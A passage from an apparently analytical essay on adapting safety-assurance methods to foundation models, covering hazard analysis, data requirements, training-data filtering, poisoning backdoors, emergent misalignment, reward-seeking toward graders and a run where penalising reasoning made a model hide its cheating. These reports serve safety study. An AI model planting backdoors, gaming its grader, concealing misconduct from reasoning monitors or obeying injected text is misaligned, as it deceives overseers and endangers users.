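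Restricting the output helps much less when the foundation model plans the car's path. Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues (2025), at the chip company Nvidia, examined such a design in *HySAFE-AI*. They assembled a reference architecture on paper from two published driving models, GAIA-2 and GenAD. The model turns camera images into a planned path using a latent representation, a compressed numerical summary of the scene that engineers cannot easily interpret.

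Pitale and colleagues considered two standard methods. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) lists the ways each part can fail and works up to the consequences. Fault tree analysis starts with a harmful event and works down to its causes. They argue that both fit a foundation model badly because its errors are statistical deviations rather than broken parts, its millions of parameters interact without a clear causal chain, and its behaviour changes with the sequence of inputs. An ordinary fault tree would show the whole model as a single box.

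Their adaptation looks inside the AI component and translates FMEA's standard prompts into AI failure modes. "Incorrect value", for example, becomes "hallucination", such as a car detecting a nonexistent pedestrian crossing a highway. McDermid and colleagues propose a similar translation, in which an integrator asks what a general kind of deviation, such as a change in the distribution of inputs, would mean in a particular setting. They ask, for example, whether French and German road signs differ in ways that could make a car's path unsafe.

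Pitale and colleagues then score each failure mode from 1 to 10 on three scales and multiply:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × difficulty of detection.

Their eight failure modes score between 80 and 252. Two share the top score of 252 (9 × 7 × 4). One is phantom obstacles that appear because the model stores its numbers at low precision, and the other is wrong predictions of how other road users will move in unusual conditions. The team adds a monitor for unfamiliar inputs and uncertain predictions, physics checks on the planned path, and a selector that accepts only paths that pass both. With these additions, both top scores fall to 63.

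These reductions are weaker evidence than they look. The scores are expert judgements, and Pitale and colleagues report no experiments. In every row, the number falls only because they lower the detection score to 1, the best value on the scale. Some of their measures, such as cleaning corrupted training data, should make errors rarer, yet the occurrence scores stay the same. They call the analysis partial and note that the extra checks could slow the car's response. None of the eight failure modes is a hostile instruction in the scene, and the closest is an ambiguous text command that the model misinterprets.

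The method also requires access to the model's architecture. An integrator that rents a closed model over the internet would usually not have this access, so its fault tree would again show the model as a single box.

### Analysing control instead of components

Analysts can use systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) without examining the model's internals. They describe the system as a set of controllers (people or software) that give commands and receive feedback. For each command, they ask whether harm could follow if the controller doesn't give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or too late.

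*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a bounded use of a language model, a tool that helps engineers with hazard analysis. The controllers include the model, the software that validates its output and the engineer on call. The hazards include an unlogged model call, a report released with unresolved errors, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. The tampered description works much like the sentence on the van, so a structured method can find this type of hazard without knowledge of the model's internals. Each hazard yields a safety constraint, so the step from hazard to requirement still works for this tool.

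### What replaces hazards in general release

A provider that releases a model for any use has no crossing, speed or braking distance from which to derive requirements. It also has no system safety process to supply the requirements that AMLAS takes as given. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), making every general-purpose model intrinsically safe or fully verified is still technically far off and, for many open-ended tasks, is "difficult even to specify".

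Providers work from threat models and capability thresholds instead. A threat model describes who or what could cause a severe harm, by what steps, and what the AI would contribute. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the provider has committed to apply stronger safeguards. Together they roughly connect harms to tests, because the threat model determines which abilities matter and the threshold determines what to test. They also cover deliberate misuse, which the pedestrian example leaves out.

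But whether a capability is hazardous depends on how it is used. McDermid and colleagues compare the thresholds to what safety engineers call particular risks, such as an aircraft engine that bursts and cuts power, fuel and hydraulic lines at once. A model that can acquire resources and run more copies of itself could use them for something dangerous, but also for cancer research or drawing cats. They argue that in traditional safety engineering, nobody can assess the risk or the benefit outside the context of use.

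The provider also has no basis for setting an acceptable failure rate. The requirement to find stop signs in 95% of frames rested on a calculation about one car and its roads. No such calculation supports a capability threshold, because nobody knows how many uses there will be or how much harm each failure would do. McDermid and colleagues observe that safety engineers may aim for less than one unsafe failure in a million operations, while attempts to get around a model's safeguards succeeded tens of percent of the time in some tests. Whether that gap is alarming depends on the context.

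Even the idea of a deviation becomes unclear for foundation models. An analyst can ask what happens if a pump delivers too much, because the intended amount is known. McDermid and colleagues think this approach works for conventional systems because those systems have a narrow scope. A chat assistant's detailed description of a stabbing may be a deviation, or it may be what a crime novelist asked for.

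Threat models concentrate on severe harms, so they can omit ordinary ones. A wrong explanation of a drug dose could kill a patient without crossing any biological weapons threshold. A hospital that builds a service on the model can analyse that hazard as an integrator, but there is no integrator to analyse it when a patient asks a public assistant directly.

### Treating the company as the system

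Two studies of frontier AI can identify hazards again because they analyse a different system, the AI company using its own model internally. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) analyses a language-model agent that helps with research at such a company and whose trustworthiness is unknown. STPA defines a hazard as a state of the system that, under worst-case conditions, will lead to a loss. Inverting a hazard gives a constraint, so the hazard that the agent sends sensitive data outside the company becomes the constraint that it must not do so.

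Mylius traced one of six losses and one of 18 hazards, and explored four unsafe control actions in detail. In one, which no test of the model alone would reveal, staff are slow to shut down the agent after an incident because research deadlines are pressing and the security staff lack the authority to insist. The analysis also found causes that an earlier safety case sketch for the same scenario had not made explicit, although the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive. Mylius did not run a rival method on the scenario and does not claim that only STPA could find these causes. The method produced useful findings on paper, but nobody has checked them against a working deployment.

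Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied a generic AI developer that uses a coding agent internally. They set aside FMEA and fault trees because both trace harm to failures of individual parts. They also rejected numerical risk models because catastrophic loss of control has never happened, so there is no record from which to estimate its rate.

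One of the eight hazards in their STPA is that the safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy, so the resulting constraint requires safeguards to match or exceed those capabilities at all times. This is reasonable, but it is as general as "identify pedestrians" and has not yet been turned into anything as specific as "5 pixels". To check it, the company would have to know the model's actual capabilities, including those it has never tested. STPA therefore has the same difficulty as AMLAS's rule on emergent behaviour.

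Carlucci and colleagues used two further methods. In the first, they treated published safety frameworks as early design documents and looked for gaps. They found that the public record identifies someone who can widen a deployment but nobody who can narrow it, though a company may have such a person without disclosing it. The second method examines how normal variations in everyday work can combine to create danger. They used it to show how a model upgrade could leave the monitoring tuned to the previous model. This method assumes that nobody is deliberately trying to defeat the controls, which limits its use for some of the threats that worry AI developers most.

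Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, used language models to suggest some candidate scenarios, and did not confirm any of the hazards at a real company. They expect that different analysts would produce different lists.

Both studies depend on a boundary around one organisation with known staff, code and procedures, and neither covers general release. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately define losses from the developer's point of view and leave societal losses to a higher-level analysis. Pitale and colleagues consider Mylius's approach less suited to finding failure modes inside an opaque model, so for a car, STPA would complement the work at Nvidia more than compete with it.

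### Uncertainty that remains

The list of requirements may never be complete, even with better hazard analysis. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) trace the gaps in safety arguments for autonomous systems to underlying causes of uncertainty. They propose extensions to conventional methods and expect these to "go some way to reducing" the gaps, so some uncertainty would remain. Burton took up the same problem at the Safety Critical Systems Club's *Safety Assurance for AI Systems* event in November 2026. Standards such as ISO 26262 assume that engineers can break a safety goal into explicit requirements and design software to behave deterministically, but learned components in an open environment undermine both assumptions.

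Some of this uncertainty is probably irreducible. Part of it comes from chance, such as glare at the wrong moment, which tests can measure but not remove. The rest comes from ignorance, which more evidence can reduce, but new vehicles and signs keep appearing on the roads after the tests end. People also keep finding new uses for general-purpose models. A team therefore can't complete the requirements before it releases a model.

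The usual reply, which Burton also gives, is that a team can manage the uncertainty by iterating. One of the four pillars in Burton's talk is a safety case that adapts through continuous monitoring and feedback. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes similar tools in Assurance 2.0, a framework for building safety arguments. They include repeated challenge and revision of the argument, and defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false. A team using these tools would record "writing in the scene may mislead the model" as a doubt to resolve, even before it had a measurable requirement.

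Iteration works well for the sign detector. If a painted van fools the model during a trial with a safety driver, the driver brakes, the team writes a new requirement and the trial resumes. Once a foundation model is in general release, its provider will see far more varied use than any trial could produce, and it can learn from mild harms in the same way. But it cannot take back help the model has already given an attacker, or recall a model that people have downloaded. For the most severe threats, the provider has to iterate before release, when it can respond only to behaviour that its own tests have revealed.

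## Data management with web-scale training data

Evidence about what went into a model would be a valuable addition to tests of its behaviour. AMLAS teams gather such evidence in the data stage. The top claim of that stage is that the data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient, and it covers the development data, the internal test data and the verification data. Paterson and colleagues support it with two smaller claims:

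- The data requirements are good enough to make it possible to develop a model that satisfies the ML safety requirements.
- The data sets meet those data requirements, with separate evidence for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance.

The claim about possibility is easy to satisfy, since Hawkins and colleagues accept that data alone cannot guarantee a safe model. Read literally, it is proved once a foundation model passes its sign-detection tests, whatever the pretraining corpus contained. The claim about meeting requirements is harder to apply to foundation models, because a team derives the data requirements from the model's safety requirements, and the provider assembled its corpus before either set existed.

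### Relevance, accuracy and balance

Hawkins and colleagues suggest relevance requirements such as using only images from a sensor positioned like the vehicle's own, which rules out aerial views, or using only X-rays from the types of machine found in UK hospitals. An integrator can write similar requirements for a fine-tuning set and for verification data. But these requirements apply to every sample, and a pretraining corpus can meet only a weaker version, which is that some of its samples are relevant. The corpus may contain thousands of photographs of British stop signs, but almost all web data is unrelated to stop signs.

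Accuracy mostly concerns labels. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal images in which a model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists settled each label by adjudication instead of majority vote. In pretraining, the label is the next token, so it always matches the text, even when the text is false. A web page that gives the wrong meaning for a road sign still supplies perfect labels for next-token prediction. Label accuracy becomes useful again in fine-tuning, where people write or rank answers and can adjudicate disagreements. It also matters in verification, because a wrong reference answer can make a good model fail or a bad one pass.

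Hawkins and colleagues give an example of poor balance in which 93.6% of the training data for a DeepMind model that detects acute kidney failure came from men, although doctors would use it for both sexes. An integrator can set the proportions of different patients, signs or weather conditions in a fine-tuning set. A verification set needs its own proportions because it deliberately over-represents hard cases. A provider would have to choose which features of its corpus to balance, from languages, regions, topics and many others, without knowing which ones are relevant to a hazard.

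A poorly balanced corpus could still cause harm on the road. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) links limited diversity of age, sex and skin tone in training data to more missed detections of people in under-represented groups. It also links a lack of accident scenes and extreme weather to failures in rare, dangerous situations. These links come from a literature review, so an integrator can use them to decide what to test, but not to estimate how much a given gap raises the risk.

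### Completeness

For a sign detector, a team can check completeness by counting combinations of conditions. Hawkins and colleagues use 43 classes of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of occlusion, meaning how much of the sign is hidden:

43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856.

A systematic check of these cells might find, for example, that the data include no half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. Hawkins and colleagues admit that the data for most practical systems cannot fill every cell. The team has to identify the gaps and explain why they don't undermine the safety case.

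Spread evenly, Hawkins's 52,000 German images would provide about three per cell, too few to establish a failure rate. To show with 95% confidence that a model finds the sign at least 95% of the time, a tester needs 59 independent images without a miss, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Doing this in every cell would take nearly a million images.

Now suppose that people can ask the model about signs in their own words. If the team allows for 20 phrasings, 10 languages and five states of the conversation, the count becomes

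16,856 × 20 × 10 × 5 = 16,856,000.

Testing to the same standard would now take almost a billion cases. Software could pair each image with every prompt, so the team wouldn't need a thousand times as many photographs, but the team would still have to run the model on each pair and mark its answers.

The team could reduce the number of cases by assuming that no failure depends on more than two factors at once. It would then only have to cover every pair of values, which takes at least 860 cases (43 signs × 20 phrasings). That assumption is risky, and AMLAS verification data are meant to include cases that combine several difficulties.

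The figure of 20 phrasings is the weakest part of the calculation. Occlusion is a scale, so a team that has tested 40% and 60% has some reason to expect similar behaviour at 50%. Phrasings have no such order, so success on 20 of them is little evidence about the next. The number of possible phrasings is also unlimited unless someone caps their length. Even with a cap of 20 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ strings of that length. Most are nonsense, but nobody could list all the meaningful ones.

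In bounded use, the integrator can avoid most of this problem by fixing the prompt in one language and not allowing conversation. This brings the count back to 16,856, although the scene could still contain any writing. In general release, users choose the phrasing, language and subject. The provider can't draw up the grid of cells, so it can't identify the gaps that AMLAS expects it to justify.

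### Reusing data collected for another purpose

In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues let a team reuse existing data sets that it considers appropriate. In a non-binding note, they advise the team to record why the data transfer to the new domain and what it has assumed about their relevance. The team must, however, justify any discrepancy between the data and the requirements. For example, JAAD, an open data set for detecting pedestrians, has extensive labels and a wide range of poses but shows few types of crossing, so a team that uses it may have to explain why it still suits the planned deployment.

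A carmaker could try to justify a web-scale corpus in the same way, by arguing that the model learned only general abilities from it and that the carmaker's own fine-tuning and verification sets have all four properties. It could cite the reused truck network in the sign-detector example as a precedent. The verification results would also be independent of the corpus, provided no test items had leaked into it. The carmaker could even present the corpus's breadth as an advantage, since Wu and colleagues argue that finite labelled data sets cannot capture the full diversity of rare driving situations.

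This is a reasonable explanation of why the model works, but it is much weaker as evidence that nothing in the corpus makes the model unsafe. A reviewer can look through JAAD, list the missing types of crossing and ask whether they matter. Hawkins and colleagues expect a team that uses US hospital data for a British system to state how patients, policies and equipment differ. Nobody could write a comparable list of differences between the web and a British road, and an integrator that rents a model usually cannot see the corpus. The truck's network is also a poor precedent, because it came from a similar driving task.

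A recorded rationale can therefore cover the useful abilities a model may gain from the corpus but omit the possible hazards. This omission matters more if particular documents strongly affect a model's behaviour. Researchers have tested for such effects by removing documents from a corpus and by adding them.

### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of a corpus

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce language models without knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. A keyword filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. In the stricter version, the team discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a shorter final phase. In the milder version, a classifier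 reviewed the flagged documents from the final phase and cleared almost half of them. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

The team tested the models on harmless questions about dual-use biology, as a proxy for weapons knowledge. It first had to fix the test, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%. When the models could not compare the options side by side, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance. The team observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

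The filtered models also resisted relearning the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Their resistance was more than ten times that of models in which developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining.

This result matters for safety cases because it traces a hazard, that the model helps someone make a biological weapon, to pretraining data. From that hazard, a provider can derive a requirement that the model lack certain knowledge, and then that the corpus lack certain documents. The filter's records and the test scores are the evidence. This reasoning doesn't depend on a list of intended uses, so it can work for a model in general release.

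However, filtering works only for some hazards. The filtered models could still use dangerous information given in the prompt, and none of the defences in the study withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied text. *Deep Ignorance* partly answers this by arguing that a person who can already search for the information gains little from the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also warns that models may acquire missing capabilities through tools such as online retrieval, which limits what any change to training can guarantee.

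O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data can keep a model from learning precise knowledge but not from developing propensities, such as producing toxic text or complying with harmful requests. Other researchers had found that models trained on data filtered for toxic content were sometimes easier to attack. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, a carmaker could not use filtering to stop a model from obeying words painted on a van.

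Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested whether filtering still works as models grow. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, filtering out either whole documents or only the medical tokens within them. An unfiltered model would need about 30 times less computation to predict medical text as well as the largest document-filtered model, and more than 7,000 times less to match the largest token-filtered model. Both methods became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for providers, although the largest model was still small by current standards.

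Filtering makes label accuracy important again, because training the filter requires text labeled as dangerous or harmless. Rathi and Radford found that filtering was highly sensitive to errors in these labels, though a stricter threshold could compensate if the model had enough pretraining computation. Even correct labels may not be enough, since text can contribute to an ability without appearing to be about it. For example, GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from fragments scattered through English documents. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as open questions whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from benign data that a filter has approved, and whether filtering can separate closely related abilities, such as offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity.

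### Poisoned documents

An attacker can put documents into a training corpus by publishing them where a developer will collect them. The aim may be a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned documents a backdoor requires. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Each corpus included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

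The attack failed with 100 documents and succeeded with 250 at every model size. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Souly and colleagues also found that success in fine-tuning depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

Gibberish is a fairly mild failure, and Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoors would survive the training that normally follows pretraining. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested both survival and a more harmful behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1% of a corpus of 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to train the resulting models as agents that operate a computer. The trigger was text that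 could occur naturally on the target's machine. When it was present, the largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest.

Ordinary capability tests would not have revealed the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, against 58.3% for the clean one. The main reservation is that this attack used far more poison than the earlier study, since 0.1% of this corpus is 100 million tokens and the earlier study's 250 documents contained only about 420,000. But Hu and colleagues recorded some successful attacks at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens.

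Clean training after the attack does not reliably remove a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples in a fine-tuning set (2%) was enough for the attack to succeed more than 90% of the time. Further training on clean examples of preferred answers then deactivated the backdoor. The same kind of preference training left Hu and colleagues' pretraining backdoor essentially unchanged. The experiments differed in several ways, so they don't show why the results differed. A provider therefore cannot cite clean later training as sufficient evidence that a backdoor is gone.

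### Writing data requirements for a corpus

Given these results, sampling is a poor way to check a corpus for poison. In the sign-detector example, the team checks bounding boxes in a random sample, which works well for common errors. If 1% of labels are wrong, a sample of 1,000 will contain about ten wrong labels. But the largest corpus that Souly and colleagues used had 260 billion tokens. If documents average 1,000 tokens each, a corpus of that size has 260 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned. A reviewer who reads 10,000 at random has about a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one, and would have to read about three million for a 95% chance. Even then, the reviewer might not recognise it, because some of the poison that Hu and colleagues used reads like ordinary technical writing.

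Percentage targets are no better. A requirement that 99.999% of tokens come from trusted sources sounds strict, but it would allow 2.6 million tokens from elsewhere in the same corpus, about six times as many as the attack needed. A provider would do better with requirements that apply to every document, for example:

- The provider records the source of each document and the date it was collected.
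- An automated filter checks every document for named dangerous topics, and misses no more than a stated share of a test set labelled by experts.
- The provider keeps the corpus, so that investigators can search it when someone discovers a new trigger.

Anthropic describes poisoning as somewhat favourable to defenders, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned samples before the defender inspects the data and the model. The requirement to keep the corpus would preserve this advantage, which is much smaller if nobody can search the data later. Records of origin are useful for the same reason, although they do not prove that a document is harmless. For example, Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which most providers would probably trust.

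How serious a backdoor is for a carmaker depends on what it makes the model do. The output filter would catch gibberish but not an empty list of signs. The carmaker could protect against this with a second detector trained on different data, which would also make its safety case less dependent on a corpus it can't inspect.

A provider of a general-use model can make a data argument for the few kinds of dangerous knowledge that its threat models identify. To support it, the provider would have to disclose more than developers had when *Deep Ignorance* appeared. In that paper, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, what method they used or how they judged the result. Legal duties to document training data may make some of these details public. Without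 them, an integrator can state that a filter exists but has no evidence of how well it works.

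## Training objectives, fine-tuning and outside suppliers

An AMLAS team has to justify both its choice of data and how it trained its model. An integrator that starts from a foundation model can do this for its own fine-tuning, but the provider made most of the training decisions and holds the records.

### What the learning stage asks for

Hawkins and colleagues require the team to use the development data to build a model that meets the ML safety requirements. The stage's top claim is that the model's development is sufficient. To support it, the team shows that the chosen model meets the requirements on the internal test data, and argues that the model type, parameters and development process suited those requirements.

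The model development log is the evidence for type, parameters and process. A team predicting how patients will fare might log that it chose decision trees because clinicians can see how the trees reach an answer. Another might log that it set a classification threshold to keep false positives below a limit. Developers also record how they avoided overfitting, where a model fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. In one example, they stop training once the loss has stayed within a small margin for 10 iterations.

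Paterson and colleagues accept that developers make some decisions for reasons other than safety, such as cost or reuse. The developers must then show that these decisions do not compromise the safety requirements.

### Decisions made before the requirement

A provider chooses a foundation model's architecture, size and training objective before anyone has written a stop-sign requirement. Only the integrator can therefore try to justify those choices against the requirement, and it is more likely to succeed for some of the three than for others.

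The claim about model type transfers best, because the integrator chooses a model after writing the requirements and can compare several suppliers' models on its internal test data. Hawkins and colleagues describe a similar comparison for a retinal diagnosis system, in which the model classed urgent cases as routine 13 times, compared with 20 times for one specialist. Such a comparison needs only the model's answers, so it works for a model from any supplier.

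An integrator can support only part of the claim about parameters. It can justify the settings it controls, such as the prompt, the number of fine-tuning steps and the learning rate (how far each step moves the model's parameters), but it has no basis for justifying the provider's pretraining settings. To support the claim about process, it would need the provider's log, and even a complete log would contain no decision about stop signs.

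The integrator also has fewer ways to correct a failure. Under AMLAS, if internal tests reveal more errors in bright sunlight, the team goes back and collects more images taken in those conditions. An integrator can add such images to its fine-tuning set. But if the cause lies in pretraining and fine-tuning doesn't fix it, the integrator has to change supplier or protect the system in some other way.

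Fine-tuning fits the learning stage well because the integrator has a written requirement, a data set chosen to meet it, a log and test results. This evidence is not enough, however, because fine-tuning can also change behaviour that the integrator did not mean to change.

### Training on one task can change behaviour on others

Betley and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave on unrelated ones, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a chat model from OpenAI, on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. When asked about other subjects, the model then said it was willing to kill humans and wanted to take over the world. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear after fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. The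 effect therefore depended on the code's apparent purpose as well as its flaws.

The best-known figure from this experiment, a 20% rate of misaligned answers, is probably too high. It comes from the fine-tuned model's answers to eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards for their interesting results. On the 48 questions they had registered in advance, the rate was 6%, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*.

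Training on bad advice has a stronger effect than training on bad code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and tested it on 44 unrelated prompts. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. After training on wrong car advice, the model answered a request for ways to make money quickly by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting, a problem that tests of its car advice would not have revealed.

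Wang and colleagues also produced the effect through reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model for incorrect answers. Because a reward is a single number and gives the model far less information than a written example, they take this result as a sign that training strengthens something the model already represents. They compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found a feature linked to toxic characters. Strengthening that feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

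Other researchers attribute the effect to the intent the data imply, or to the training process. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the question as still open. An integrator therefore has no accepted theory for predicting which fine-tuning datasets are safe.

Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect much less common than the early reports suggested. They fine-tuned 12 open models of up to 671 billion parameters on secure and insecure code, and scored each model's completions of 240 neutral prompts. Only two models, each above 200 billion parameters, became more misaligned in both repetitions of the experiment, and three more did so in one.

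Emergent misalignment also occurs in small models, however. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that a model with only 7 billion parameters gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time after fine-tuning on wrong advice, although over 95% of its answers had been aligned before. The type of data probably explains much of the difference. Schreiber and Goldstein cite another team's results for a single 32-billion-parameter model, which showed no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code but about 42% after training on medical data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 26.8% to 34.5% on unrelated prompts after medical, sports and financial fine-tuning.

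There are several ways to reduce the risk:

- **Stopping early.** In five of the seven runs where insecure code caused misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein could avoid it by stopping at a point where the model had learned at least 90% of the task.
- **Smaller steps.** They could not stop GPT-4o's training partway, because OpenAI gives outsiders no access to intermediate versions. Cutting the learning rate to 3% of its usual value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance.
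- **Mixing in ordinary data.** In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of each fine-tuning set was ordinary chat, and only one of six models became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18%.
- **Repairing the model.** Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment from insecure code by training on about 200 harmless examples.

The stopping rule in the AMLAS example might not stop training early enough. In one run with the largest model, the last safe version came at step 8 of 40, when the model had already learned 93% of the task. If an iteration means one training step, a rule that waits for 10 steps without much change could not stop training before step 10. The rule guards against poor performance on new examples of the same task, so it does not detect changes outside that task. Stopping early also does not fully solve the problem, since one model that seemed safe behaved much like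 the fully trained version when testers used adversarial prompts.

Wang and colleagues found that even training on a mixture of right and wrong answers can cause misalignment, depending on the share of wrong ones. Label accuracy therefore matters for behaviour outside the task as well as within it, including for a careful carmaker that would not deliberately train on wrong answers. Harmless data can cause smaller problems. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a finding that benign fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51% in one class of models.

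Evidence that fine-tuning met one requirement is therefore not evidence that it met any other. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* offers a better design. It compares each fine-tuned model with its original and with a control trained on matched harmless data, which separates what fine-tuning changed from what was already there. An integrator could do the same for every behaviour in its requirements each time it fine-tunes.

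For the sign detector, that would include checking whether fine-tuning for fog has made the model more likely to follow instructions painted on a van. When a model is released for general use, there is no such list, so the provider has to sample behaviour widely and accept that its tests will miss some changes.

### Models that learn to satisfy the grader

Internal test results are the most direct evidence in the learning stage, but they become harder to interpret when developers use reinforcement learning. A model may learn to do whatever the grader (the automated process that scores its answers) rewards, instead of what its developers want. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, this model and one that has learned to do what its developers want will act the same and get the same test scores.

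*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The team fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. These taught one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and taught the other the reverse. The team then gave both copies a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If the model acts on what it believes the grader rewards, the two copies should behave differently.

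The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run without safety training. An earlier version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded task completion, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap between the two rates grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

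These versions were not released products, and safety training might have changed the result. The upward trend also varied between tasks. Still, Højmark and colleagues think ordinary remedies may fail, because training has nothing to penalise when a model correctly predicts what the grader will reward. They also argue that this tendency depends on context and may be stronger in tasks that resemble the model's training. A voyage planner that works through many steps with software tools resembles those tasks more than a sign detector with a fixed prompt does.

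An integrator could run this kind of test without the provider's training log if it can fine-tune the model. Højmark and colleagues used it on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose parameters anyone can download. The average shift in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points in a version trained to cheat on its tests and 33 in the unmodified model.

### What a training record can reveal

Some facts about training are hard to recover from the finished model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

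During the run, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with cheating became 26% more frequent in its solutions. A reviewer who read only the reasoning could have concluded that the model was cheating less. The share of cheats that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the solution features track the number of cheats, unmentioned cheats roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without this exposure of the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

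An AMLAS development log might have missed this accident, because the log records decisions and nobody decided to penalise the reasoning. To find it, a reviewer would need a record of what the training software actually scored. The penalty weakens any safety case that relies on reading a model's reasoning to catch misconduct, because it makes the reasoning less reliable as evidence without improving the model's behaviour.

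The incident also suggests that a provider could make a learning-stage claim without knowing how people will use its model. It could claim that no reward or penalty during training depended on the model's written reasoning, and support this with its training code and records, whether the model is meant for bounded use or general release. Training the model this way would preserve a means of detecting harm, but would not show that the model is safe.

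### How AMLAS-RL adapted the framework

Engineers have already adapted AMLAS once to a kind of training it did not fit, reinforcement learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS-RL, which keeps the six stages but changes some of the artefacts. A reinforcement learner generates its own data by acting, so the data stage produces a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan instead of three fixed data sets. In the learning stage, the development log must include the reward function, the formula that scores the model's actions.

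They demonstrate the method on a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle must have at least a 60% chance of reaching its goal before its energy runs out, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and collide with an obstacle on no more than 10% of missions. Over 1,000 internal trials, it reached the goal 60.2% of the time, spent an average of 15.94 steps in unsafe zones, and collided in about 7.6% of trials.

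Imrie and colleagues accept these results as meeting the requirements, but the evidence is weak. With 1,000 trials, a measured rate of 60.2% is compatible with a true rate from about 57% to 63%. An average of 15.94 steps does not show that every mission stayed below 20. The verification team then ran 250 trials in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle. It reached the goal in only 57.6% of them and averaged 23.48 steps in unsafe zones, so Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the data stage.

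The example also shows why a reviewer needs the reward function. As printed, the formula is

reward = progress towards the goal − cost,

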